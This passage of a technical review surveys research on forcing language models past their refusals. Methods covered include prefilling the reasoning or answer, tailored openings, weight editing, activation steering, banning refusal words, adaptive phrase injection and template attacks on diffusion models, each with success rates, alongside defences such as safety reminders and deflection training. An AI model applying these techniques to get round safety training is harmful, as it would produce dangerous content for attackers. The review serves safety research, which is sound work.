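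Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also report that their method beat the prompt-based search by up to 64 percentage points on Llama. But the two methods had aimed at differently worded agreements. When the researchers gave both the same wording, the prompt-based search did about as well on Llama and Gemma, and placing the text inside the answer kept a clear advantage only on Qwen. A handful of easily produced openings is therefore the more pressing problem for a defender.

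### When the model reasons first

Special tokens mark where a reasoning model's thinking begins and ends, so an attacker can put the opening text in either the reasoning or the final answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly put it at the start of the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, successful attacks usually produced harmful content in the reasoning, but the model often refused in its final answer.

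With its reasoning prefilled, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to only 25% of the requests, even when all 115 openings were tried. It typically continued by briefly explaining why the request was not allowed, then refused. Leaving the reasoning stage empty and putting the opening at the start of the final answer raised the any-strategy rate to 100% for gpt-oss-120b and 99.4% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

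The runs without prefilling help to separate the effect of emptying the reasoning stage from that of supplying an opening. Emptying the reasoning stage alone raised the rate for 115 tries on gpt-oss-120b from 0.6% to 29.6%, and adding the openings raised it to 100%. So the model's refusals depended heavily on its reasoning, where it seems to decide whether to refuse, but most requests also needed an opening to overcome the refusal.

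An attacker can't always make a model skip its reasoning. The Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models mostly still produced reasoning after a marker meant to end it before it began.

Models that resisted general-purpose openings did worse against tailored ones. Struppek and colleagues wrote an opening for Qwen3-Next Thinking that resembled the model's own reasoning about harm. It succeeded on 54.8% of the requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy, and on 83.8% when they also cut the reasoning short. A similar opening for gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 92.2% without emptying the reasoning stage. The researchers did little prompt engineering for either opening, so the lower figures in the table above are best read as results against an attacker who hasn't studied the model.

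### Does harmful reasoning count if the answer refuses?

Struppek and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model writes harmful instructions in its reasoning, even if it then refuses in its final answer. They read a selection of these outputs and found the harmful parts well organised, often as numbered steps or working code. Counting these cases is right when estimating the risk from open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can read the instructions in its reasoning despite the later refusal.

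Counting harmful text anywhere in the output as a success is less suitable for finding out whether refusals survive. A model that writes harmful text in its reasoning but refuses at the end has recovered from the forcing, though too late, and users of a hosted service that hid the reasoning would see only the refusal. The study doesn't report how often the final answer was safe, so its figures for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 reasoning models don't show whether a model gave in completely or recovered late. Separate success rates for harmful text anywhere in the output and harmful text in the final answer would show this.

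The two judges also seem to have treated these cases differently. The first, gpt-oss-safeguard, had written instructions to count any useful harmful content, whatever warnings or refusals came with it. The second, Qwen3Guard, used its own predefined categories. In one published example, Qwen3-Next Thinking listed ways to carry out a chemical attack in its reasoning and then refused. The first judge scored the output 0.8 out of 1 and the second labelled it harmless, so it would not have counted in the main results. (In another example with the same pattern, both judges found harm.)

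This may explain much of the apparent strength of Qwen3-Next Thinking:

| Model | Best strategy, gpt-oss-safeguard alone | Best strategy, Qwen3Guard alone | Best strategy, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 88.8% | 99.4% | 87.2% |

The judges nearly always agreed on the Instruct model, which has no separate reasoning stage. The three figures in each row can come from different strategies, so the gap for the Thinking model does not directly show how many answers the judges disagreed on. Still, either judge alone would have made the Thinking model look about as vulnerable as the Instruct model. Struppek and colleagues reasonably present the combined score as a cautious lower bound on attack success, but such a bound does not measure robustness.

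### Are the forced answers any good?

A high success rate would matter less if prefilling also made the model less capable, so the researchers prefilled answers to harmless test questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally solves 96.2%. When the researchers left its reasoning empty and supplied an opening, its score fell by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. The imitation system message, the strategy that worked best across the six models, lowered the score by 17.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell by an average of 14.8 points from 70.3%.

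The two Qwen3-Next models' MATH-500 scores fell little or not at all, except with openings that disrupted the text. The damage to gpt-oss therefore probably came mostly from the missing reasoning, although scores varied widely between strategies, so the opening mattered too. The tailored opening for gpt-oss, which kept some reasoning in place, lowered its scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. A well-prepared attacker can apparently make the model comply while keeping most of its ability.

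How far this carries over to harmful requests is uncertain. Most of the ClearHarm requests ask for general information, which a model can often recall without much reasoning, and Struppek and colleagues did not test technically complex ones. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but they expect most to be largely accurate because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Vega and colleagues were less confident about the older models they tested, noting that some answers counted as harmful were vague or possibly wrong.

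Anyone who can prefill an open-weight model can also change it permanently. "Abliteration" edits a model's weights to remove its refusals, and people have published such versions of many popular models. Struppek and colleagues asked three of them the ClearHarm requests five times each, with no prefilling:

| Model | Edited weights, five tries | Best strategy, five tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
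|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty when prefilled | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

They conclude that editing the weights works about as well as prefilling when the attacker can try every strategy, but that comparison gives prefilling 23 times as many tries. With five tries each, editing did better on all three models, and by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling has the advantage that the attacker only needs to control how the original model generates text, without editing it.

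The researchers also had GPT-5.2 compare the most helpful answer from each approach and choose the more detailed one. For gpt-oss-120b, it chose the prefilled answer 86.9% of the time. For Qwen3-Next, it chose the edited model's answer 85.8% of the time with the Instruct version and 92.2% with the Thinking version. The best prefilled answer seems to have come from up to 115 candidates and the best edited one from five, which would favour prefilling and make the Qwen3-Next result more convincing than the gpt-oss one. GPT-5.2 had no instructions to assess accuracy.

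### Which providers allow prefilling?

The provider of a hosted model can decide whether to allow prefilling, and Anthropic has reversed its position. An earlier Anthropic guide recommended prefilling as a powerful way to enforce formats or keep a role-play character consistent, although prefilling did not work with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a visible reasoning stage. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 onward now reject any request that ends with a partly written answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the first of the 4.6 models, dates from February 2026 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

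Older Claude models still accept prefilling, but they are being phased out. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives end-of-life dates of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5. It lists no date for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The same document describes one narrow exception for the newer models. If a model stops partway through an answer because of a refusal, the service may issue a one-time code that lets a different, eligible model continue the partial answer. The developer has to use the code within five minutes and send back the text the first model wrote. A mismatch produces an error, so the exception doesn't let users supply their own opening.

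The block also seems to apply when another company resells access, though this rests on a single user's report. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a Databricks customer, cormierjohn, reported getting the same error from Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks.

Other providers differ in whether they allow prefilling. DeepSeek documents it as a beta feature of its own API. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service block prefilling, as Anthropic does for Claude 4.6, and that both open- and closed-weight models were vulnerable through providers that accept it. Whether an open-weight model is vulnerable can therefore depend on whether the service running it checks who wrote the last message.

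Blocking prefilling stops users from starting the model's answer, but it doesn't make the model's refusals more durable. It also prevents outside researchers from measuring that durability, so there are no independent figures for the newest Claude models to compare with those for Kimi or gpt-oss. Developers who used prefilling for legitimate reasons need a substitute. *Claude API errors* recommends options including structured outputs, which also force the model's words by imposing a format on the answer.

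## Where does a reasoning model decide to refuse?

A reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so the model may decide whether to refuse long before its answer begins, or change that decision late in the reasoning. The prefilling results for gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next showed that tampering with the reasoning changes how often these models refuse, but they did not show which part of the reasoning matters.

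### Does the reasoning affect the outcome?

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open-weight models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, the model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers after each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the chain of thought made no difference, scores should vary about as much among answers that share a chain of thought as among answers that don't.

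| Model | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, answers sharing a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

(The first two are "distilled" models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate text from its much larger R1.)

Small groups exaggerate the drop. Suppose one answer in 25 complies by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196, but it is 0 in four of the five groups and 0.4 in the fifth, which averages 0.08. This could explain part of the drop in the first three models, but not the fall of over 90% in gpt-oss-20b. Individual requests provide more convincing evidence. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model complied every time after two of its five chains of thought and refused every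 time after the other three.

### Which sentences carry the decision?

To find where a model decides whether to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut its chains of thought after each sentence. From each cut, they had the model regenerate the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times. The ten outcomes vary until the text before the cut has settled the decision, and then they agree.

They ran this test on the distilled Llama model and gpt-oss-20b, with 32 requests each. They chose only requests whose scores varied widely overall (a standard deviation of at least 0.43, out of a maximum of 0.5) but hardly at all once the chain of thought was fixed (at most 0.03). If every answer to a request was either a full refusal or full compliance, the model complied in roughly a quarter to three-quarters of its answers, and whether it complied depended almost entirely on which chain of thought it had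 written.

In the distilled Llama model, the disagreement dropped sharply over the first few sentences and often vanished after the first one. In gpt-oss-20b, it shrank gradually over the whole chain of thought.

The selection makes sense because there is no decision point to locate when a model always refuses. But it guarantees that the outcomes start out mixed and end in agreement, so only how the disagreement shrinks is informative. The test can't show how common such requests are, or where the decision falls on requests that the model refuses every time. Each model also had its own set of requests, so some of the difference between the models may come from the requests. Because gpt-oss-20b refuses most plainly harmful requests, its published examples are milder, such as a post arguing for a ban on surrogacy.

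The researchers then forced the distilled Llama model to start with particular opening sentences, 15 times each. All the sentences came from its own earlier chains of thought, so the model was prefilled with words it might well have chosen. Small differences in framing changed the scores a great deal. The paper lists 28 openings for six requests. Nine of them describe the harmful request as coming from a user or "someone", and their average scores were all 0.07 or lower. Fourteen others treat the task as the model's own, and their average scores were between 0.18 and 0.99.

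The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest both models inherited the pattern from R1, their shared teacher. They didn't test the openings on a model with a different teacher, though, and describing a request as someone else's might encourage any model to assess it before answering.

### Is the outcome fixed even earlier?

For most requests, much of the decision to refuse or comply seems to be made before the reasoning starts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal states of four models at the first token of their reasoning. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where 50% is chance. Predictions from the first word itself were much less accurate. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome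 unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests.

This is compatible with the sentence-by-sentence results. The classifier compares different requests, so it can do well by detecting which ones look harmful. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same request, using only requests on which the runs disagreed. The model's state at the start could decide the outcome for most requests, with a minority still depending on how the reasoning begins.

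### Text and internal state

A chain of thought is text, but a model also computes activations, the internal numbers that represent each token at each layer. In chat models that don't reason, shifting the activations along a single "refusal direction" often switches refusals off. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works on the distilled Llama model, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses.

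The researchers computed the direction as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then shifted the activations towards the harmless side, which they call steering, and varied the reasoning in the model's context when it answered.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% or 43% |
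| None | Yes | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering | No | 48% |

(The 39% and 43% come from directions measured at the end of the request and the end of the reasoning.)

In the last row, the researchers kept the text written under steering, switched the steering off and let the model answer normally. The model still complied with about half the requests, so the text alone produced much of the effect. Steering with the original reasoning left in place had a slightly smaller effect, and combining the two came close to the sum of their separate effects. An attacker who changes only the text or only the activations therefore leaves the other still favouring refusal.

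However, the model can use its earlier reasoning only by computing activations from it, so compliant text must also shift the model's internal state. The experiment separates the effect of the text the model reads from the effect of a shift that researchers add to that state directly.

Yang, Meier and colleagues also argue that the original reasoning rebuilds the refusal, because removing it raised compliance under steering from 39% to 70%. But they don't report a run with the reasoning removed and no steering applied. Struppek and colleagues found that emptying the reasoning stage of gpt-oss-120b was enough to produce some harmful answers, so part of the increase here could have the same cause. The 48% should also be compared with a run that samples fresh reasoning without steering, since the distilled Llama model sometimes reasons its way to complying even when it isn't steered.

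The study covers one model and one answer per request. Its figures are the best from a range of layers, which makes steering look more effective. The researchers' preferred classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 answers. The gap between 39% and 43% therefore means little, but the gaps between 39%, 70% and 94% are too large to dismiss.

Yamaguchi and colleagues had less success with the same Llama model when they removed a refusal direction from its activations and let it generate new reasoning. On 24 requests that all four of their models refuse, the average compliance score was 0.29 with a direction measured at the end of the prompt and 0.89 with one measured over the reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning has its own refusal signal, at least in this model. In the distilled Qwen model, the prompt direction produced the higher score, 0.82 compared with 0.71 for the reasoning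 direction.

### Forcing a model towards refusal

The same sensitivity can be used to make models safer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced the reasoning to start with a single safety-related word. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the distilled Llama model, and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the distilled Qwen model. Longer phrases, of up to eight tokens, did not work consistently better. These models nearly always begin their reasoning with an agreeable filler word, even when they later refuse, so replacing that word may account for some of the improvement.

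A better-known method from January 2026, SafeRemind, waits for a suitable moment. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, noticed that safe answers from the distilled Qwen model often followed reasoning in which the model questioned whether the request was harmful. Such questions also tended to appear where the model's entropy was low. Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token, and it is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. Kim and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had committed itself to a course. (It could also just mean that these questions start with predictable words.)

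SafeRemind checks the entropy at each line break in the reasoning. The first time it falls below a threshold, the software inserts a fixed passage of three sentences and the model carries on from there. Kim and colleagues compared this with inserting the passage at fixed places:

| Where the reminder goes | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Maths problems solved |
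|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| In the reasoning, always | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning, at low entropy | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The entropy trigger was somewhat less safe, but it led to fewer needless refusals and almost no loss in math performance. On the same harmful requests, SafeRemind also raised the share of safe answers from 67% to 98% for the distilled Llama model and from 93% to 99% for QwQ 32B.

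The inserted "reminder" also instructs the model when to refuse. It consists of a question about whether the request is harmful, followed by a rule that the model must not respond if the request involves any of 14 kinds of content. The list closely matches the categories of Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers, so the safety scores may be inflated. The refusal figures, however, come from matching phrases as broad as "illegal", which could overstate refusals and so exaggerate the drawback of inserting the passage.

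Ri and colleagues retested the method on four other models with harder requests, using a shorter reminder consisting only of a question, up to three times per answer. Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 32.5%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 44.9%. With Phi-4-Reasoning, harmful compliance fell by 14 percentage points and needless refusals rose by 32. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b changed much less. These results suggest that a reminder mostly makes a model more reluctant in general and does little to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

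Evidence is mixed on when a reasoning model decides to refuse. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), safety text led to more refusals of harmful requests when it was placed at the start of the reasoning than in the middle or at the end. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that, in models that handle images as well as text, correcting one of the first three reasoning steps is usually enough to make the answer safe. But the passage from Kim and colleagues made 99% of answers safe even when it came after all the reasoning. A forceful enough instruction can apparently change whether the answer is safe until the model starts writing it.

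### A new decision point, or more chances to recover?

If reasoning gives models many chances to recover, an unsafe start should do limited damage. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models continue the first 200 words of another model's reasoning on 313 harmful requests. The less safe source was a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which by itself answers only 14% of the requests safely. The safer source was the 32-billion-parameter version.

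| Model | Safe answers, own reasoning | After the 1.5B model's opening | After the 32B model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

Every model answered safely less often after the unsafe opening, but still more often than the model that wrote the opening, so they recovered some of the time. The largest distilled model had the biggest drop. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the safest to begin with, still answered safely about three times in four.

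Recovery seems rarer once the reasoning has become openly harmful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined unforced answers to 1,000 harmful prompts and found that harmful reasoning usually led to a harmful answer. This correlation may not be causal, because the requests that draw out harmful reasoning may be the ones a model was going to answer anyway.

Ri and colleagues tested the effect of individual passages more directly. They found the places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, then sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought contained a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no detectable effect on the answer. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the reasoning had switched.

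Extra reasoning can also undo a refusal. Turning it on made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, but it made gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse both.

In the distilled models, reasoning mostly moves the decision whether to refuse from the start of the answer to the start of the chain of thought, where it is about as easy to force. The evidence that reasoning gives a model extra chances to recover is stronger for gpt-oss, whose larger version usually returned to a refusal when Struppek and colleagues prefilled its reasoning with general-purpose openings. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to recall and apply written safety rules as they reason, whereas the distilled models only learned to imitate R1's text. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that imitation teaches a model to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't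 fully work as deliberation. However, the two models they compared also differ in size, so they can't be certain that training is the cause.

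## What happens when words are blocked or inserted in the middle of an answer?

Chat models usually sample their words, so they sometimes comply with a request they would otherwise refuse, even when nobody interferes with their output. This happens more often at higher temperatures. Tests that block or insert words need the rate of compliance without interference as a baseline.

### Refusals lost to chance

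In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the baseline on seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They recorded which of 2,650 requests, about half of them harmful, each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten answers to each request at three temperatures and counted a refusal as kept only if a majority of three classifier models judged the sampled answer to be a coherent refusal too.

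| Temperature | Refusals kept, average | Refusals kept, range | Refused requests with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples, range by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.8% | 94.0% to 99.7% | 3.2% to 17.2% |
| 1.5 | 95.1% | 90.6% to 98.6% | 5.9% to 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.9% | 84.0% to 97.9% | 14.5% to 38.2% |

(The averages give equal weight to each model on each of three sets of requests.)

The failures cluster on a minority of requests, presumably the borderline ones. At T = 1, about 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals failed in each sample. If every request had carried that same risk, 43% of them would have failed at least once in ten samples, but only 17% did.

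A lost refusal isn't always a harmful answer, because some of the refused requests were harmless and some of the sampled answers were gibberish. For Qwen2.5-7B, Howard and colleagues break down the results for harmful requests only. Coherent non-refusals rose from 4.3% of samples at T = 1 to 6.2% at T = 2, and gibberish rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

The models also used truncation, which limits each draw to the more likely tokens. With its default truncation, Llama-3.1-8B produced gibberish in 99.97% of answers at T = 2, so the researchers switched it to a method designed for high temperatures. The results at T = 2 therefore apply to fairly careful sampling, and cruder settings might make answers incoherent before making them harmful.

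Raising the temperature changed how the models worded their refusals more than whether they refused. Among Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests, the share with a standard opening fell from 75.8% at T = 1 to 51.1% at T = 2. On one set of requests examined more closely, 43% of samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, yet the model kept 93% of its refusals. So departing from the usual wording rarely stops a model from refusing. Prefilling prevents far more refusals because it puts words of agreement in place of the refusal, whereas random sampling often produces another way to decline.

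Howard and colleagues preserve more refusals by having the model start each answer greedily. If the first few tokens match a known refusal opening, the model continues greedily and the user gets that refusal. As soon as the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples an answer normally. At T = 2, this raised the average share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%.

The method had little effect on requests whose greedy answer wasn't a refusal. Their median response time rose by 2.2% to 4.3%, and at least 98.1% of them still got an ordinary sampled answer. However, the method also preserves mistaken refusals. On one set of harmless requests, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% under ordinary sampling at T = 2 and 68.5% with the method on.

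The same study found that models rarely switch from complying to refusing partway through an answer when their output isn't altered. Of 8,512 greedy refusals, only 31 opened as if to comply and then declined, and 29 of those declined before giving any of the requested content. This fits Qi and colleagues' argument that models get little practice at refusing after a bad start.

### Blocking the words of a refusal

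An attacker can also ban refusal words at every step, so the model can't return to a refusal later in the answer. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) combined such a ban with a forced, agreeable opening. They then trained the models to resist by answering a safer question on the same topic. For example, a trained model asked how to steal from a museum would explain how museums protect their collections.

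The researchers built the training data from 100 harmful requests:

1. GPT-4o rewrote each request as a harmless question on the same topic.
2. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote a safe answer to the harmless question and a harmful answer to the original request. Both began with the same words of agreement, taken from a list of 34 openings.
3. Training taught each model to prefer the safe answer when it received the harmful request.

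On the 520 AdvBench requests, with the ban and the forced opening in place, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Original | After deflection training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.6% | 34.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.3% | 8.5% | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | 13.1% | – |

The last column covers training on examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, a method from Qi and colleagues. A model trained this way still needs refusal words to recover, and the attacker can keep suppressing them. By contrast, a deflecting answer uses much the same vocabulary as any helpful answer on the topic, so to block it the attacker would have to ban words that the harmful answer also needs.

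The choice of training objective made a large difference. Rachidy and colleagues used contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which minimises this loss, where p is the request, y⁺ the safe answer and y⁻ the harmful one:

L = −log σ( β log π(y⁺ | p) − β log π(y⁻ | p) ) − λ log π(y⁺ | p)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are constants. The first term widens the gap between the two answers, and the second directly makes the safe answer more likely. With DPO, the more common method, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 72.6% of requests, compared with 8.5% under CPO. One possible reason is that DPO trains only on the gap between the two answers, relative to the original model. It can widen that gap by making the harmful answer less likely, without making the safe answer likely enough to replace it.

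The test always combined blocked words with a forced opening, so it doesn't show what blocking does alone. In the sampling results, about half of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals at T = 2 already avoided the standard phrases, which suggests that blocking may be much weaker without the opening. The forced opening was also agreeable, like the 34 in the training data. Struppek and colleagues had the most success with quite different openings, and the trained models might do worse against those.

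The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each answer only as safe or unsafe, so the figures don't separate deflections from broken text. The published answers from Llama 2 under attack contain many misspellings, before and after the training.

Most plain harmful requests still got a refusal after training. The share of answers with refusal phrases fell by less than two percentage points for Llama 2 and Mistral, but from 95.8% to 85.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. None of its new answers was harmful, so Llama-3.2-3B apparently deflected some requests that it used to refuse openly. For the original Mistral, phrase matching found a refusal in 93.3% of answers and the judge found harm in 36.2%, so at least 29% contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

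### Inserting text when a refusal is likely

Prefilling always intervenes at the first token. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, instead let the model write and watched for signs that it was about to refuse. At every step, their method, Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection, computes the average probability of a set of refusal-related tokens. When this average passes a threshold, it inserts a fixed phrase that steers the model towards helping. A second rule keeps the model from ending its answer early.

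The rate of harmful answers, averaged across four sets of requests and four judges, rose from 2.15% to 61.04% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 4.69% to 58.50% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 26.76% to 59.68% for Mistral-7B.

Chae and colleagues also compared adaptive insertion with ordinary prefilling on the Llama model. How much the timing seemed to help depended on which of two judges scored the answers. One of them, StrongREJECT, is designed to discount jailbreaks that produce nothing useful.

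| Requests | Prefilling, StrongREJECT | Adaptive, StrongREJECT | Prefilling, GPT-4o | Adaptive, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 28.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| HarmBench | 12.5% | 52.5% | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| HEx-PHI | 33.1% | 72.1% | 68.0% | 72.9% |
| AdvBench | 27.1% | 91.4% | 74.2% | 93.9% |

With GPT-4o as judge, the gain was five percentage points or less on three of the four sets. Adaptive insertion may have mainly made the harmful answers fuller, and the rule against ending early could account for part of that. Chae and colleagues conclude that timing the insertion by the model's refusal signals is crucial, but the methods they compare differ in more than timing.

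The insertions also came earlier than "the middle of an answer" suggests. The software usually intervened at the first or second token for Qwen and around the third for Llama, although sometimes not until the fourteenth or sixteenth. Only Mistral's refusals typically began later. So for two of the three models, the results mostly reflect the same weakness at the start of an answer that prefilling exploits.

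Chae and colleagues wanted the harmful outputs as training data, because preference training requires rejected answers and a well-tuned model seldom writes a harmful one. They therefore used the model's normal refusal as the preferred answer and its output after the insertion as the rejected one. A safety classifier then removed any pair in which the refusal wasn't safe or the rejected answer wasn't harmful.

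They trained on these pairs with a method called SimPO:

L = −log σ( (β/T) log f(r⁺ | x) − (β/T′) log f(r⁻ | x) − γ )

In this formula, r⁺ is the refusal, r⁻ is the harmful answer, T and T′ are their lengths in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the refusal should outscore the harmful answer. Dividing by length makes the method compare average log probabilities per token. Otherwise a short refusal would tend to score higher than a long harmful answer just because it has fewer tokens.

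With 2,000 harmful prompts, the training cut the average rate of harmful answers from 37.1% to 7.6% for a version of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and from 35.4% to 16.9% for Mistral. Scores on three general ability tests changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The quality of the rejected answers mattered. Mistral's rate rose to 41.2% when they came from another attack that often produced broken sentences.

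These rates are for plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether the trained models could withstand another insertion. The training pairs give little reason to expect that they could, because every preferred answer is an ordinary refusal from the first token, and none shows a model refusing after words have been inserted into its answer.

### Models that fill in words in any order

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right, so the start of the answer and the start of the writing process can come apart. The common kind works like this:

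1. The answer begins as a row of blanks.
2. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank at once, using the request and whatever text already stands on either side.
3. The software fills some of the blanks with the predicted tokens, often choosing those where the model is most confident. This is called committing to a token.
4. The process repeats until no blanks remain. Committed tokens normally stay fixed.

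(Papers on these models call the blanks "masked" positions, which has nothing to do with token masking.)

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated the divergence test of Qi and colleagues on two tuned versions of the diffusion model LLaDA. On 150 harmful requests, the tuned and untuned models differed most at the earliest steps and the difference soon faded, whether the models filled in the blanks from left to right, by confidence or at random. Shallow alignment in these models therefore seems to follow the order in which they fill in tokens.

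Position still matters, though. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, placed a fixed sentence at different points in a blank 128-token answer before the model began. The sentence either agreed to help or refused. These are the resulting rates of harmful answers:

| Model | Inserted sentence | None | At the start | A quarter in | Halfway | Three-quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
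| LLaDA, tuned | Agrees | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, tuned | Agrees | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, untuned | Refuses | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, untuned | Refuses | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

In LLaDA, inserting a sentence of agreement even three-quarters of the way through the answer made harmful answers much more common. In one published example, the tuned model opened with a refusal but gave harmful content after the inserted sentence. In Dream, an insertion in the second half had little effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments matter wherever they fall in the answer, but this holds much better for LLaDA than for Dream.

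One experiment varied the timing by committing a single refusal word at a chosen step. Committing it very early made the untuned models safer, but doing so after about the eighth step had little effect. The software committed a refusal word only if one was already the top prediction for some blank. If that happened less often at later steps, part of the decline in effect came from fewer interventions.

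### How long a refusal signal lasts

A diffusion model keeps revising its predictions until it commits, so researchers can watch a refusal become more or less likely before any word is final. Wang and colleagues tracked the combined probability of a set of refusal-related tokens over the first 16 positions. They measured the most consecutive steps it stayed above a threshold before the software filled the blank.

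| Model | Final answer | Refusal token appeared as a top prediction | Refusal token committed | Average length of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Safe | 100% | 98% | 21.28 steps |
| LLaDA-8B | Unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.41 steps |
| Dream-7B | Safe | 100% | 100% | 18.77 steps |
| Dream-7B | Unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.86 steps |

On this evidence, an unsafe answer is usually preceded by a refusal signal that fades before it becomes text. The appearance rates are weaker evidence than they look because the token sets contain some ordinary words, which could be predicted for other reasons, and the threshold was low, at about 0.6% probability for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream. The difference in how long the signal lasts is stronger evidence, but it is still a correlation, and the requests that led to unsafe answers may have produced weaker signals from the start.

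Wang and colleagues tested the idea by committing a refusal token as soon as its signal had lasted three steps and outweighed the signs of compliance. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Scores on maths and news classification barely changed. If fading signals were the main reason for LLaDA's unsafe answers, the improvement would probably have been larger, but many signals may have been too weak or too brief to trigger the rule.

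### Silent and wordy refusals

Diffusion models can be forced in a way that has no close equivalent in ordinary chat models. The attacker supplies a partly written answer with gaps throughout, and the model fills them in. Jeung and colleagues found that one such template attack succeeded on 82.9% of requests to LLaDA and 84.4% to Dream.

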